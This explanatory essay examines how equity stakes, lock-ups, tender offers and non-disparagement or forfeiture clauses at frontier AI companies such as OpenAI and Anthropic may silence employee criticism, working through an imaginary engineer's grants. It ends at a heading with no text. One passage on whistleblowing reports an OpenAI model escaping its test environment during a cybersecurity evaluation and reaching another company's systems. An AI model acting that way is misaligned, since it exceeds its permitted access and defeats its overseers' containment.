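# Employee equity and silence in AI companies: how financial stakes affect internal dissent

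## Staff equity, exit contracts and the routes from money to silence

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current systems) pay their staff largely in equity. Equity here means any stake whose worth depends on the company's value, including shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, and the profit-participation units that OpenAI once gave its staff in place of stock. These employees also know things that the public does not, such as what the next system can do and how carefully the company is handling it. Since 2024, former employees and journalists have asked whether the money discourages internal dissent, which here means staff criticism of the company's conduct, whether made to managers, regulators or the public.

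Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early hires with far larger holdings pull the average up.

### One grant, from job offer to cash

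Ruth, an imaginary engineer, accepts a job at a private AI company. Her offer includes a salary and 4,800 restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to deliver one share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually working at the company for a set time. Investors last paid $100 a share, so the grant is worth $480,000 on paper.

Ruth's grant vests, or becomes hers to keep, over four years. None of it vests before the twelve-month mark, called the cliff. If she resigns or the company dismisses her in month eleven, she leaves with no shares. At the cliff she gets a quarter of the grant, 1,200 shares, and then another 100 each month.

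Vested shares in a private company are still not cash, because the stock has no open market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with US regulators before listing, states that its main class of stock had no public market before the offering. Staff at such a company mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell shares to approved buyers at a set price. Ruth's company holds one in month 30, when she has 3,000 vested shares and 1,800 unvested. The price is $250 a share, and each employee may sell up to a fifth of their vested shares. Ruth sells 600 for $150,000. The company chose the date, the limit and who could take part.

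Six months later the company goes public. Its shares now have a market, but Ruth cannot sell yet because she is under a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may sell only some of their shares or none. Lock-ups customarily last 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. When Ruth's lock-up ends, in month 42, she holds 3,600 vested shares, which would bring her $1.08 million before tax at a market price of $300 each. Her last 600 RSUs have still not vested, and the listing does not change that. *Shares eligible for future sale*, model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley, keeps staff shares subject to vesting and lock-up agreements even after the company has registered them for public sale.

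Real lock-ups can be more gradual than Ruth's. Anthropic's let staff sell some shares on the first day of trading and releases the rest in steps over roughly the next year, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes.

### What a leaver may have to sign

Suppose Ruth quits. Three promises may bind her, and people often confuse them. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which she probably signed when she joined, is a promise to keep specified information secret. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. In a release of claims, she gives up the right to sue over anything that happened before she signed, usually in return for severance pay. The table shows how a typical version of each would treat four sentences.

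| Ruth's sentence | NDA | Non-disparagement clause | Release of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a friend: "The next model launches in May." (secret, not critical) | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Online: "The safety policy on the company's website is too weak." (public, critical) | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Online: "The unreleased model failed its last safety test." (secret, critical) | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
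| To the company's lawyer: "You owe me last year's bonus and I will sue." | Allows | Allows | Allows the sentence, bars the suit |

A court might not enforce these promises, and the law protects some reports to regulators whatever the contract says. The second row shows how far a non-disparagement clause reaches. The clause bars Ruth from posting a sentence that any stranger could post after reading the website, even though she knows more about the policy than the stranger does.

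None of these promises has to involve equity. A forfeiture clause ties them to it by letting the company cancel equity if the holder breaks a condition. Cancelling vested equity is often called a clawback. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Such agreements can also bind people who have no equity.

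### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for Ruth's position comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1970 he described how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). He argued that loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes members put off leaving and try harder to fix things from inside. Managers learn that something is wrong through either exit or voice, but voice also gives them the reasons.

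An employee can resign and explain why. A non-disparagement clause prevents the explanation, so outsiders can attribute the resignation to burnout or a better offer.

In his later essay *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had assumed people generally lose nothing by exit unless loyalty holds them back, while voice typically takes time, effort and perhaps money. The first assumption doesn't hold for staff with unvested equity. If Ruth leaves in month 30, she gives up 1,800 unvested shares, worth $450,000 at the tender price. By Hirschman's reasoning, this should make her *more* likely to speak up, since someone who cannot easily leave a company has more reason to fix its problems.

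That prediction fits customers and citizens better than employees. A shop cannot dismiss a customer for complaining, but Ruth's manager can force her out for it, and she would then lose the same 1,800 shares. Managers may also take criticism for disloyalty, so even a loyal employee may keep quiet if she expects this. Later writers on employment therefore added another response to Hirschman's scheme, in which people see the problem but stay and put up with it.

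In most firms, that kind of silence mainly harms the firm itself. With frontier AI it also harms outsiders, who can test a product once it is on sale but before then have only what the company chooses to publish or show them and what its staff pass on. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer think their most powerful internal models are safe to release, which outsiders could not have learned by using the public products.

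Sayidali and colleagues give the more specific case of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask what would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government. Hardly anyone outside the company could have given that warning. This is why *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes whistleblower protections as "a critical mechanism for surfacing risks".

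### Four routes from equity to silence

Go back to Ruth in month 30, just after the tender offer. She has 2,400 vested shares, worth $600,000 at the tender price, and 1,800 unvested ones. She thinks the company is cutting corners on safety tests. Her equity could discourage her from saying so by four routes:

1. She could lose vested equity. With a forfeiture clause in her contract, the company could cancel the 2,400 shares because she criticised it, or because she would not promise to refrain. This threat can follow her after she leaves.
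2. The company could shut her out of sales. She would keep her shares, but if the company leaves her out of the next tender offer, her $600,000 stays a number on a statement.
3. She could lose unvested equity. Vesting normally stops when employment does, so a dismissal would cost her the 1,800 shares without any special clause.
4. She shares an interest in the company's value. Nobody has to threaten her. If her criticism scares off customers or brings in a regulator, her shares fall along with everyone else's.

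The first three routes can work even if the company never uses its powers, because Ruth only has to believe that it might. A company's record of never cancelling equity is therefore weak evidence that nobody felt threatened.

A shared interest in the company's value is a much smaller deterrent, at least for one person making one remark. If Ruth's post lowered the share price by 1 per cent, she would lose about $10,500 across all 4,200 shares, compared with $600,000 under a forfeiture clause. The shared interest also gives her colleagues a reason to resent her if she speaks. It probably matters more through its effect on what she believes, because it gives her a reason to hope that the company is behaving well before she has decided whether there is anything to criticise. The other routes hold back criticism that someone has already formed, but this one might keep Ruth from forming it, in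 which case she would not feel silenced.

Money can also make it easier to speak out. Once Ruth has sold her shares and put the proceeds elsewhere, she can live for years without a salary, and the company can no longer shut her out of a sale she has already made. Hirschman's essay also allowed that the cost of voice can turn into a benefit, because some people find taking part in a cause rewarding, and a rich person can better afford to find out whether she is one of them. But this freedom comes from cash, and a rising share price makes the proceeds of her earlier sale look too small to leave on and increases the value of the unvested shares she would forfeit by leaving.

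On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that new wealth would lead staff to leave. Even if many did, they would not necessarily speak out. Someone who leaves rich to start a company, and hopes to do business with their former employer, may have new reasons not to criticize it.

### What silence can mean

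Staff at an AI company may rarely criticize it in public because their equity discourages them. They may also agree with the company's conduct, be satisfied because managers listen to complaints in private, or be afraid. An outsider would see the same silence in each case, so silence alone doesn't show that equity is the cause.

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) classifies employees' silence by whether they withhold what they know out of resignation, out of fear, or to protect colleagues and the organisation. It predicts that observers will misjudge the motives behind silence more often than those behind speech, because silence gives them less to go on. The prediction is theoretical and was not measured, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong for outsiders watching a secretive company.

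Michael Knoll and colleagues later tested a questionnaire on these motives with 8,222 people in 33 countries, adding selfish silence to the list. Equity could contribute to several of these motives. An engineer might stay silent out of fear of a forfeiture clause, or out of self-interest, to protect the share price. A colleague who thinks public criticism would only help a less careful rival has a prosocial motive, and might stay silent even without shares.

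Silence is also common among employees without large financial stakes. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, most often a concern about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. The sample was small and drawn entirely from part-time business students at one university. Still, employees at an AI company that paid only salaries would presumably often stay silent too, so the question is how much silence equity adds.

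Counting critics does not show how much employees withhold, because people who speak up a lot may still be holding things back. An employee can argue about AI policy online every day, for example, and never mention a failed test. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis, found only a weak negative correlation between voice and silence, about −0.15. Voice was more closely associated with a belief that speaking up would have an effect, while silence was more closely associated with a lack of psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without being punished.

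*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or would make their working lives harder. The psychologists would call these motives resignation and fear, and neither is explicitly about equity. The interviews come from campaigners, who may well hear more from worried insiders than from contented ones.

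An anonymous survey could find employees who have concerns but haven't voiced them. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has designed one for staff at six frontier developers, with trivia questions about the industry to catch impostors. A survey would have more trouble detecting the effect of equity on an employee whose stake has already persuaded her that there is nothing to report, since she would truthfully answer that she has no concerns. Comparing what employees say before and after their incentives change may help more in such cases. When a company drops a forfeiture clause or a lock-up ends, the same people's incentives change from one week to the next, and anyone can check whether they start to talk.

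## How profit-participation units worked and what replaced them

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its profit-participation units (PPUs) with ordinary stock. A PPU gave an employee a contractual right to a share of the company's future profits, up to a cap. OpenAI used PPUs because it had an unusual corporate structure.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn money from this arm up to a limit, and anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors' limit was 100 times their investment. OpenAI agreed on a separate limit with each holder and expected later limits to be lower.

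Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Board members who held a stake could not vote on payouts or on other decisions where financial interests might conflict with the mission. The company evidently thought that a stake could bias a director's judgement. The rule covered only the board, although the staff who built and tested the models also held stakes.

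By 2023 staff held their units through two holding companies, both named Aestas. Vox published the contract governing one of them in May 2024, and Business Insider reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed it. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. OpenAI could also reinvest all the money that came in and pay the holders nothing.

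Any profits would also have reached the staff late. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, took the order of payment from documents that Fortune had seen:

1. OpenAI's first investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75 per cent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share drops to 49 per cent, until it has made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the staff share another 49 per cent, until they have earned about $150 billion.
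4. As holders reach these caps, their stakes revert to the nonprofit.

Until Microsoft recovered its money, everyone else could receive at most a quarter of the profits. In *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, Kahn (2023) supposed that OpenAI earned its first profit, $350 million, in 2024. Microsoft would have taken $262 million, leaving at most $88 million for the other investors and the staff. Kahn then assumed that the profit would double every year, which he called hugely optimistic, and still found that paying off Microsoft would take a decade. An employee who wanted money sooner had to sell her units to someone willing to wait for the profits.

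### A PPU from grant to departure

Suppose Ruth, the imaginary engineer, had joined OpenAI in early 2023 with $2 million in PPUs. One reported offer was for that amount and capped the units' growth at ten times.

Ruth pays nothing for her units. In *OpenAI isn't selling equity — it's selling shares of profits*, Raines cites an account of OpenAI's offers in which the company valued PPUs at the latest price investors had paid for them. Candidates reportedly did not learn how many units they would get or how many existed. Ruth would have known that OpenAI valued her grant at $2 million, but not what fraction of the profits it represented.

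Under the 2023 agreement, her units vest on the same schedule as the RSUs in the earlier example. At the original price, $500,000 worth vest at the one-year cliff, and then about $41,700 worth vest each month for three years. OpenAI could agree to a different schedule with anyone.

Staff reportedly had to hold a grant for two years before selling any of it. By then, half of Ruth's grant would have vested, worth $1 million at the original price. Fortune (2024) reported that when the Japanese investor SoftBank bought staff holdings in late 2024, sellers again needed a grant more than two years old. The article calls the holdings "restricted stock units", a sign that people used these terms loosely even at the time.

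After two years, Ruth could sell her units only if OpenAI arranged or approved the sale. The agreement barred her from transferring them without the company's consent. In a tender offer, the manager, another OpenAI entity, decided who could sell, who could buy, how many units could be sold, when, and at what price.

If Ruth left, her unvested units lapsed. She had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose her vested units as well, a condition that OpenAI (2024) repeated in its letter to departing staff. (The agreement contained other powers to cancel vested units, which are covered with the exit papers.) If she signed, she kept her right to payouts but lost any vote and any right to see the company's books. Once a year, she could pay an accounting firm to check whether she had received everything due to her, but the firm could tell her nothing beyond that answer.

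OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units whenever it chose, for cash at fair market value. Someone who needed the cash might have welcomed this. But an employee who left in 2024 expecting the units to triple would have lost any later gain if forced to sell at the 2024 price, even though OpenAI had not cancelled any units.

### What the cap did to the payoff

Under the reported cap, if Ruth's grant was worth *G* at the start and its uncapped value has since grown to *m* times that, the most she can get is *G* × min(*m*, 10). If *G* is $2 million, she can never receive more than $20 million.

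| Growth since grant | Capped PPUs | Same stake, no cap | Cost of a further 10% fall, capped | Cost of a further 10% fall, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | $1m | $1m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| 5 times | $10m | $10m | $1m | $1m |
| 10 times | $20m | $20m | $2m | $2m |
| 15 times | $20m | $30m | nothing | $3m |

Up to the cap, a PPU gave Ruth the same interest in the company's value as a share would have. Above it the interest fades. At 15 times, the underlying value could fall by a third before her maximum payout dropped at all, so she could publish something damaging and lose nothing through the share price. (A buyer would probably knock a little off even then, since a fall brings the cap's edge closer.)

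How firm the ten is I'm tempted to call uncertain, but the record is simply thin.

The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* pieced together the investors' caps from public statements but could not establish how employee equity worked. In its announcement, OpenAI had said only that it would negotiate caps with each holder.

Ruth's units could reach their cap on paper long before OpenAI had any profits to share. In early 2023 investors bought staff units at a company valuation of roughly $27 billion, The Information reported. The valuation was $157 billion by the end of 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025. If her units had risen in step, Ruth's $2 million would have become about $11.6 million at the $157 billion valuation and reached the $20 million cap at $270 billion. Real units rose more slowly because each funding round created new claims on the same profits. Meanwhile the company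 was losing money, perhaps as much as $5 billion in 2024 according to an estimate that Raines cites, so each new price reflected only what the latest buyers expected of the future.

One apparent purpose of the caps was to make holders care less about profit and more about the public interest. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that they worked. He argues that holders with little left to gain become more averse to financial risk, and so less willing to give up value today for later benefits, including those of stricter safety standards. An employee close to her cap fits this description, because she can gain almost nothing more but could still lose a great deal. She also has good reason to sell at the first chance, which makes her more dependent on whoever decides when she can sell.

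### PPUs, options, RSUs and listed shares

The table compares the terms of the 2023 agreement with typical terms for the other three. Contracts vary, and some listed companies issue shares with few or no votes.

| | PPU | Option, private company | RSU, private company | Listed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder has | A claim on future profits, reportedly capped | A right to buy a share at a fixed price | A promise of a share | The share itself |
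| Votes | No control; none at all after leaving | None until she buys the share | None until the share arrives | Usually one per share |
| Selling | Only with the company's consent | Usually barred; the resulting share is restricted | Usually barred; the resulting share is restricted | To anyone, once any lock-up ends |
| Information | A leaver cannot see the books | No stockholder's rights until she buys | No stockholder's rights until delivery | Regular public accounts |
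| Company's discretion | Sets sale price, timing and participants; can buy leavers out | Controls most sales | Controls most sales | Cannot block an ordinary sale |

A PPU left its holder freer than an option would have in one respect. People who leave a start-up with options often have about three months to buy the shares or lose them, and some cannot afford to. Ruth did not face that deadline because her PPUs required no purchase.

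In most other ways she was in a weaker position. Suppose she criticises OpenAI and the company wants to punish her. If she owns listed shares in her own brokerage account, the company has to find a contract term she broke, sue her and win, and she may have sold the shares by then. If she owns PPUs, the company can just leave her out of the next sale. To challenge that, she has to sue over a contract that lets the company choose the participants, without access to the accounts that might show her units' true value.

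Company law might not help her much either. OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company, and Weiss notes that such a company's contract can reduce or even remove the managers' duties to the owners. Corporations have less freedom to limit their directors' duties.

The restrictions on sales gave OpenAI leverage over its staff, but the evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI imposed them to control anyone. The Aestas agreement blocks transfers that would create a regular market in the units or push the number of registered holders above 2,000. Either could have brought new tax or reporting obligations, so even a company with no interest in silencing its staff would have had reason to limit trading.

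### The change to ordinary stock

In May 2025 Altman told staff that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one AI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors also had reasons to want the change. The Information reported that it would satisfy a commitment OpenAI had made to backers including SoftBank, and that removing the caps made a stock market listing possible again.

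The caps on new investment had already fallen far below 100 times the original investment. Altman said in 2021 that they were in the "single digits", according to the forum post, which also cites reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so it might not have limited anyone's returns for long.

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, which exchanged old claims for new ones, on 28 October 2025, as its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission and wider interests alongside those of its stockholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same type of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. Existing PPUs became common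 stock, and newer grants are often RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* by Aspiriant, a wealth adviser seeking OpenAI employees as clients. In December 2025 OpenAI also dropped its one-year vesting cliff, which *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) attributes to competition for engineers.

After the caps were removed, money that would once have gone to the nonprofit could go to the holders. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected that profits meant for charity might end up with investors, cofounders and employees. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversaw the change, chose not to oppose it after winning concessions.

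At a $500 billion valuation, and on the same simple assumption about her units, Ruth's stake would be worth about $37 million without a cap instead of $20 million. OpenAI's description of the new structure gives no exchange rate between old units and new shares, so the company may have given capped holders fewer shares to offset the removal of the cap. If it did not, an employee in her position who thought the nonprofit was getting a bad deal would have been arguing against her own gain of about $17 million.

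The staff's share of OpenAI is less certain than many accounts suggest. At the recapitalisation, the Foundation held 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Investors and current and former employees shared the other 47 per cent. Reuters' *OpenAI earmarks $50 billion for employee stock grant pool, The Information reports* (2026) says that OpenAI had handed out $80 billion in vested equity, or 16 per cent of a company worth $500 billion, and had set aside another 10 per cent for future grants. The 16 per cent is only a rough guide to what staff own, because it leaves out unvested grants and may include stock that employees have since sold. A more detailed breakdown circulated in 2026, but The VC Corner's *OpenAI's Cap Table Just Leaked. Here's What's Actually Inside* (2026) notes that the document was labelled "estimated/reconstructed".

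Sources also disagree on how much of a PPU sale the employee kept after tax. Aspiriant describes PPUs as typically producing capital gains. VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)* treats them as deferred pay and claims that OpenAI structured its 2024 tender offers as wages, which would raise the tax rate by about 17 to 22 percentage points. On a $1 million gain, the difference is $170,000 to $220,000, a fair part of what someone might live on after quitting. The Aestas agreement gives each holder a capital account and a share of profits and losses, as a partnership does. That fits Aspiriant's description better, though it does not show how OpenAI reported any particular sale.

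The new stock removed the caps but did not give staff a market to sell in. Aspiriant still warns OpenAI employees that tender offers have eligibility rules and give them only a few weeks to decide. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing but had not settled on a date.

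## Contracts that forbid criticism, with and without equity at stake

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that few people outside the company knew about. Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) reported that the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

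Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used contracts that forbid criticism, but nobody has reported that either company made keeping vested equity conditional on complying with them. Their cases help to separate the effect of a ban on criticism from the added effect of putting equity at stake.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Suppose Ruth joined OpenAI at the start of 2023 on the terms described above and resigns in April 2024. By then, PPUs worth about $600,000 at their original price have vested. To keep them, she has 60 days to sign the release of claims that the Aestas agreement requires.

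The "General Release and Separation Agreement" OpenAI sends her also contains the lifelong non-disparagement clause and the duty to keep it secret. She cannot sign the release without accepting both. A careful reader could have found the 60-day condition in the equity papers years earlier, but she is not shown the ban on criticism until she is leaving.

A departing employee also has very little time to decide. A second Vox report, published on 22 May 2024 with many of the documents, described two people whose papers expired after seven days, although the equity contract allowed 60. One asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. The other asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

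Vox reported that most former employees gave in, but it published no count. One man refused and took legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers, dropping the threat to cancel his units but warning that he would be excluded from future share sales. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy made all of this more effective. Ruth could not safely ask former colleagues what they had signed, so she was unlikely to learn that somebody had refused. Job candidates who had never heard of the term could not negotiate over it. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that the ban covered hundreds of former employees and argues that many current employees did not know about it.

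Outsiders had to guess why people were leaving OpenAI. When Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling future superhuman systems, left that May, his whole statement was "I resigned", and several days of speculation followed. Piper gave the exit agreement as the reason former staff were not talking, which is probably true of many of them but cannot be the whole explanation. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture on the same day her report appeared. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy there, said he had no non-disparagement obligation to the company.

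### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people. He could say this publicly because he had declined to sign a contract that forbade criticizing the company.

Kokotajlo had no assurance that OpenAI would relent when he gave up his equity. He said at the time that it was hard to value, but that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If so, and if it was worth the nearly $2 million mentioned earlier, his family had at most about $350,000 in other wealth.

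He also did not become completely free to speak, because the confidentiality promises he had made on joining still applied. Of Ruth's four sentences, he could now write the one saying that a published safety policy was too weak, but not the one revealing that an unreleased model had failed a test. He had been ready to give up most of his family's money for the right to express opinions and discuss things that were not secret.

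Few people would make that trade, and nobody knows how many considered it. Kokotajlo's case shows that the threat could fail against a determined person. It provides little evidence of how often the threat succeeded, since those who gave in had promised not to mention it.

### Who signed, and who knew

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first report. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a commentary on the affair, reproduces the apology. Vox's second report then showed who had signed the papers.

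| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | A leaver who signs no release within 60 days loses vested units; the company may also cancel the vested units of anyone it dismisses |
| Letter to departing staff | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Reminds the leaver of the 60-day condition |
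| Separation agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Adds the lifelong ban and its secrecy, in return for letting the leaver keep vested units |

The documents don't prove that Altman knew, though Gizmodo took them as a sign that he did. All three signatures on the signature page were his, but chief executives sign long contracts that their lawyers have prepared, and signing this one doesn't show that he read it. He may also have known that departing employees had to sign a release without knowing what else it contained, because the lifelong ban was in a separate document that Lightcap signed.

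That charitable reading doesn't fit the apology very well, though. Altman said he had not known about the cancellation of equity, but the contract he had signed provided for it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the contract without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

Kwon told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. By his account, some managers therefore knew by roughly mid-April. OpenAI was pressing at least one departing employee to sign within seven days that spring, though Vox did not give the exact date of the email. The company released its former employees only after the press had the story.

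### The reversal

OpenAI first said publicly that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The statement may well be true, but OpenAI had had little occasion to cancel anyone's units. It had no reason to cancel those of people who had signed and kept quiet. Kokotajlo had not signed, but he had quit in April, so his 60 days could not have run out by 17 May, and OpenAI had not yet had to decide whether to cancel his.

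Within days, OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the papers. The company released them from their promises not to criticise it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It did not say how many people were still bound by such a clause. They may have included some senior leavers, who tend to know the most, because people usually get a mutual clause by negotiating for it.

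Outsiders could not easily check whether everyone else had received the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed one, and borrowed an idea from internet companies that feared secret government demands for customer data. Such a company posts a notice that it has never received a demand. If one arrives, the company may not mention it, but it can take the notice down, and readers can infer why. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee who is free to criticise the company can say so, while someone still under a secret ban cannot disclose it. A person who stays silent when asked might therefore be under the ban, but they might also have missed the question or want nothing more to do with the subject. The method is therefore much better for identifying people who are free to speak than those who are still bound.

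### Paying for silence with equity the employee already owns

Whether OpenAI could have enforced the promise depends partly on what it gave in exchange. American and English courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something for it, which lawyers call consideration. Under the separation agreement, the departing employee got permission to keep vested equity.

Suppose an employer tells Ruth in June that it will pay her salary for May only if she promises never to criticise it. She has already earned that salary, so the employer is offering her nothing new, and a court would normally find no consideration for her promise. If vested units are like earned wages, OpenAI was offering former employees something they already owned in exchange for their silence.

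OpenAI had a reasonable reply. Signing a release had always been a condition of keeping the units, and Ruth accepted that condition when she accepted the grant. On this view, the company was enforcing the original terms rather than adding a new one.

That reply justifies the release better than it justifies the ban. The equity papers made Ruth's units conditional on her giving up her legal claims. If she was willing to do that, the company already owed her the units, and it gave her nothing extra for a lifetime of silence. OpenAI would have had to argue that "a release" meant any document it chose to give her, including one with terms unrelated to legal claims. A court might accept that if the contract let the company decide the form of the release, but the argument seems a stretch for a promise as large as this one.

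The company could also have pointed to a promise of something it did not already owe her, such as a place in future share sales. The consideration argument gives little protection because a company can redesign the agreement to avoid it. Courts rarely ask whether the consideration was fair, only whether there was any, so OpenAI could probably have repaired the defect by adding a small cash payment. OpenAI released most of its former staff from their agreements before any court had to rule on the argument.

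### Why a threat can work even if a court would reject it

Now suppose Ruth's lawyer tells her that the ban is probably unenforceable. She still has to decide whether to refuse it. Let *p* be the chance that OpenAI cancels her units if she does, *w* her chance of winning them back in court, *F* her legal fees and *V* the value of the units. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States, refusing costs her on average

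*p* × (*F* + (1 − *w*) × *V*).

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that she has $600,000 in units, a 30 per cent chance of having them cancelled if she refuses to sign, and a 70 per cent chance of then winning them back in a lawsuit that costs $150,000 in fees. Refusing would cost her an expected $99,000, while signing would cost her no money. Even if she were certain to win, the expected cost of refusing would be $45,000, because she would have to pay for the lawsuit.

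An average also understates Ruth's difficulty. OpenAI could cancel her units by sending a letter, and she would then have to do all the work of getting them back. A case might take years, during which she would not know whether she would recover their value, and she can't pay a lawyer with units she can't sell.

After the papers became public, some outsiders proposed commissioning a legal memo to explain why the agreements were unenforceable, hoping that former employees would then feel able to talk. Others objected that these were wealthy people who could hire their own lawyers. Both sides had a point. A leaver with seven days to decide might have gained a lot from a ready-made analysis. But a memo could only have raised Ruth's estimate of *w*, and with these numbers nearly half the cost remains even when *w* is 100 per cent. Some leavers also just wanted a quiet life, so a memo would not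 have persuaded them to talk.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the argument about OpenAI took place, accused Anthropic of a similar practice. He said he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to disparage the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

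Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days. He said that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely put such terms into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission and said it had been removing the terms since 1 June, shortly after the OpenAI story broke. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising a safety concern.

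McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his own agreement had clearly forbidden him to discuss its terms or its existence, though Anthropic had since released him from it.

Under the consideration argument, Anthropic's agreements were much easier to enforce than OpenAI's, because severance is money the company doesn't already owe. Suppose a company dismisses Ruth and offers her $80,000 to sign. She would be getting something new in return for her silence, so a court would be more likely to hold her to the deal. She would still be much better off than under OpenAI's agreements, because she could refuse to sign and lose only the $80,000, keeping her $600,000 of vested equity.

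Habryka is right that the two practices did similar damage through secrecy, since in both cases outsiders could not know whose praise or silence the company had paid for. But the practices seem to have differed in how many people they reached, because companies mostly pay severance to people they let go. An employee who resigns over a safety decision usually gets none, so they have no reason to sign anything. OpenAI's terms applied to anyone who left with vested units, including people who quit in protest.

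Anthropic's correction also did not clearly protect criticism on subjects other than safety. In October 2024 the company wrote into its safety policy that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. A former employee who wanted to criticise a military contract or the company's lobbying would have had to decide whether that counted as a safety concern, and Anthropic might have disagreed.

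### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

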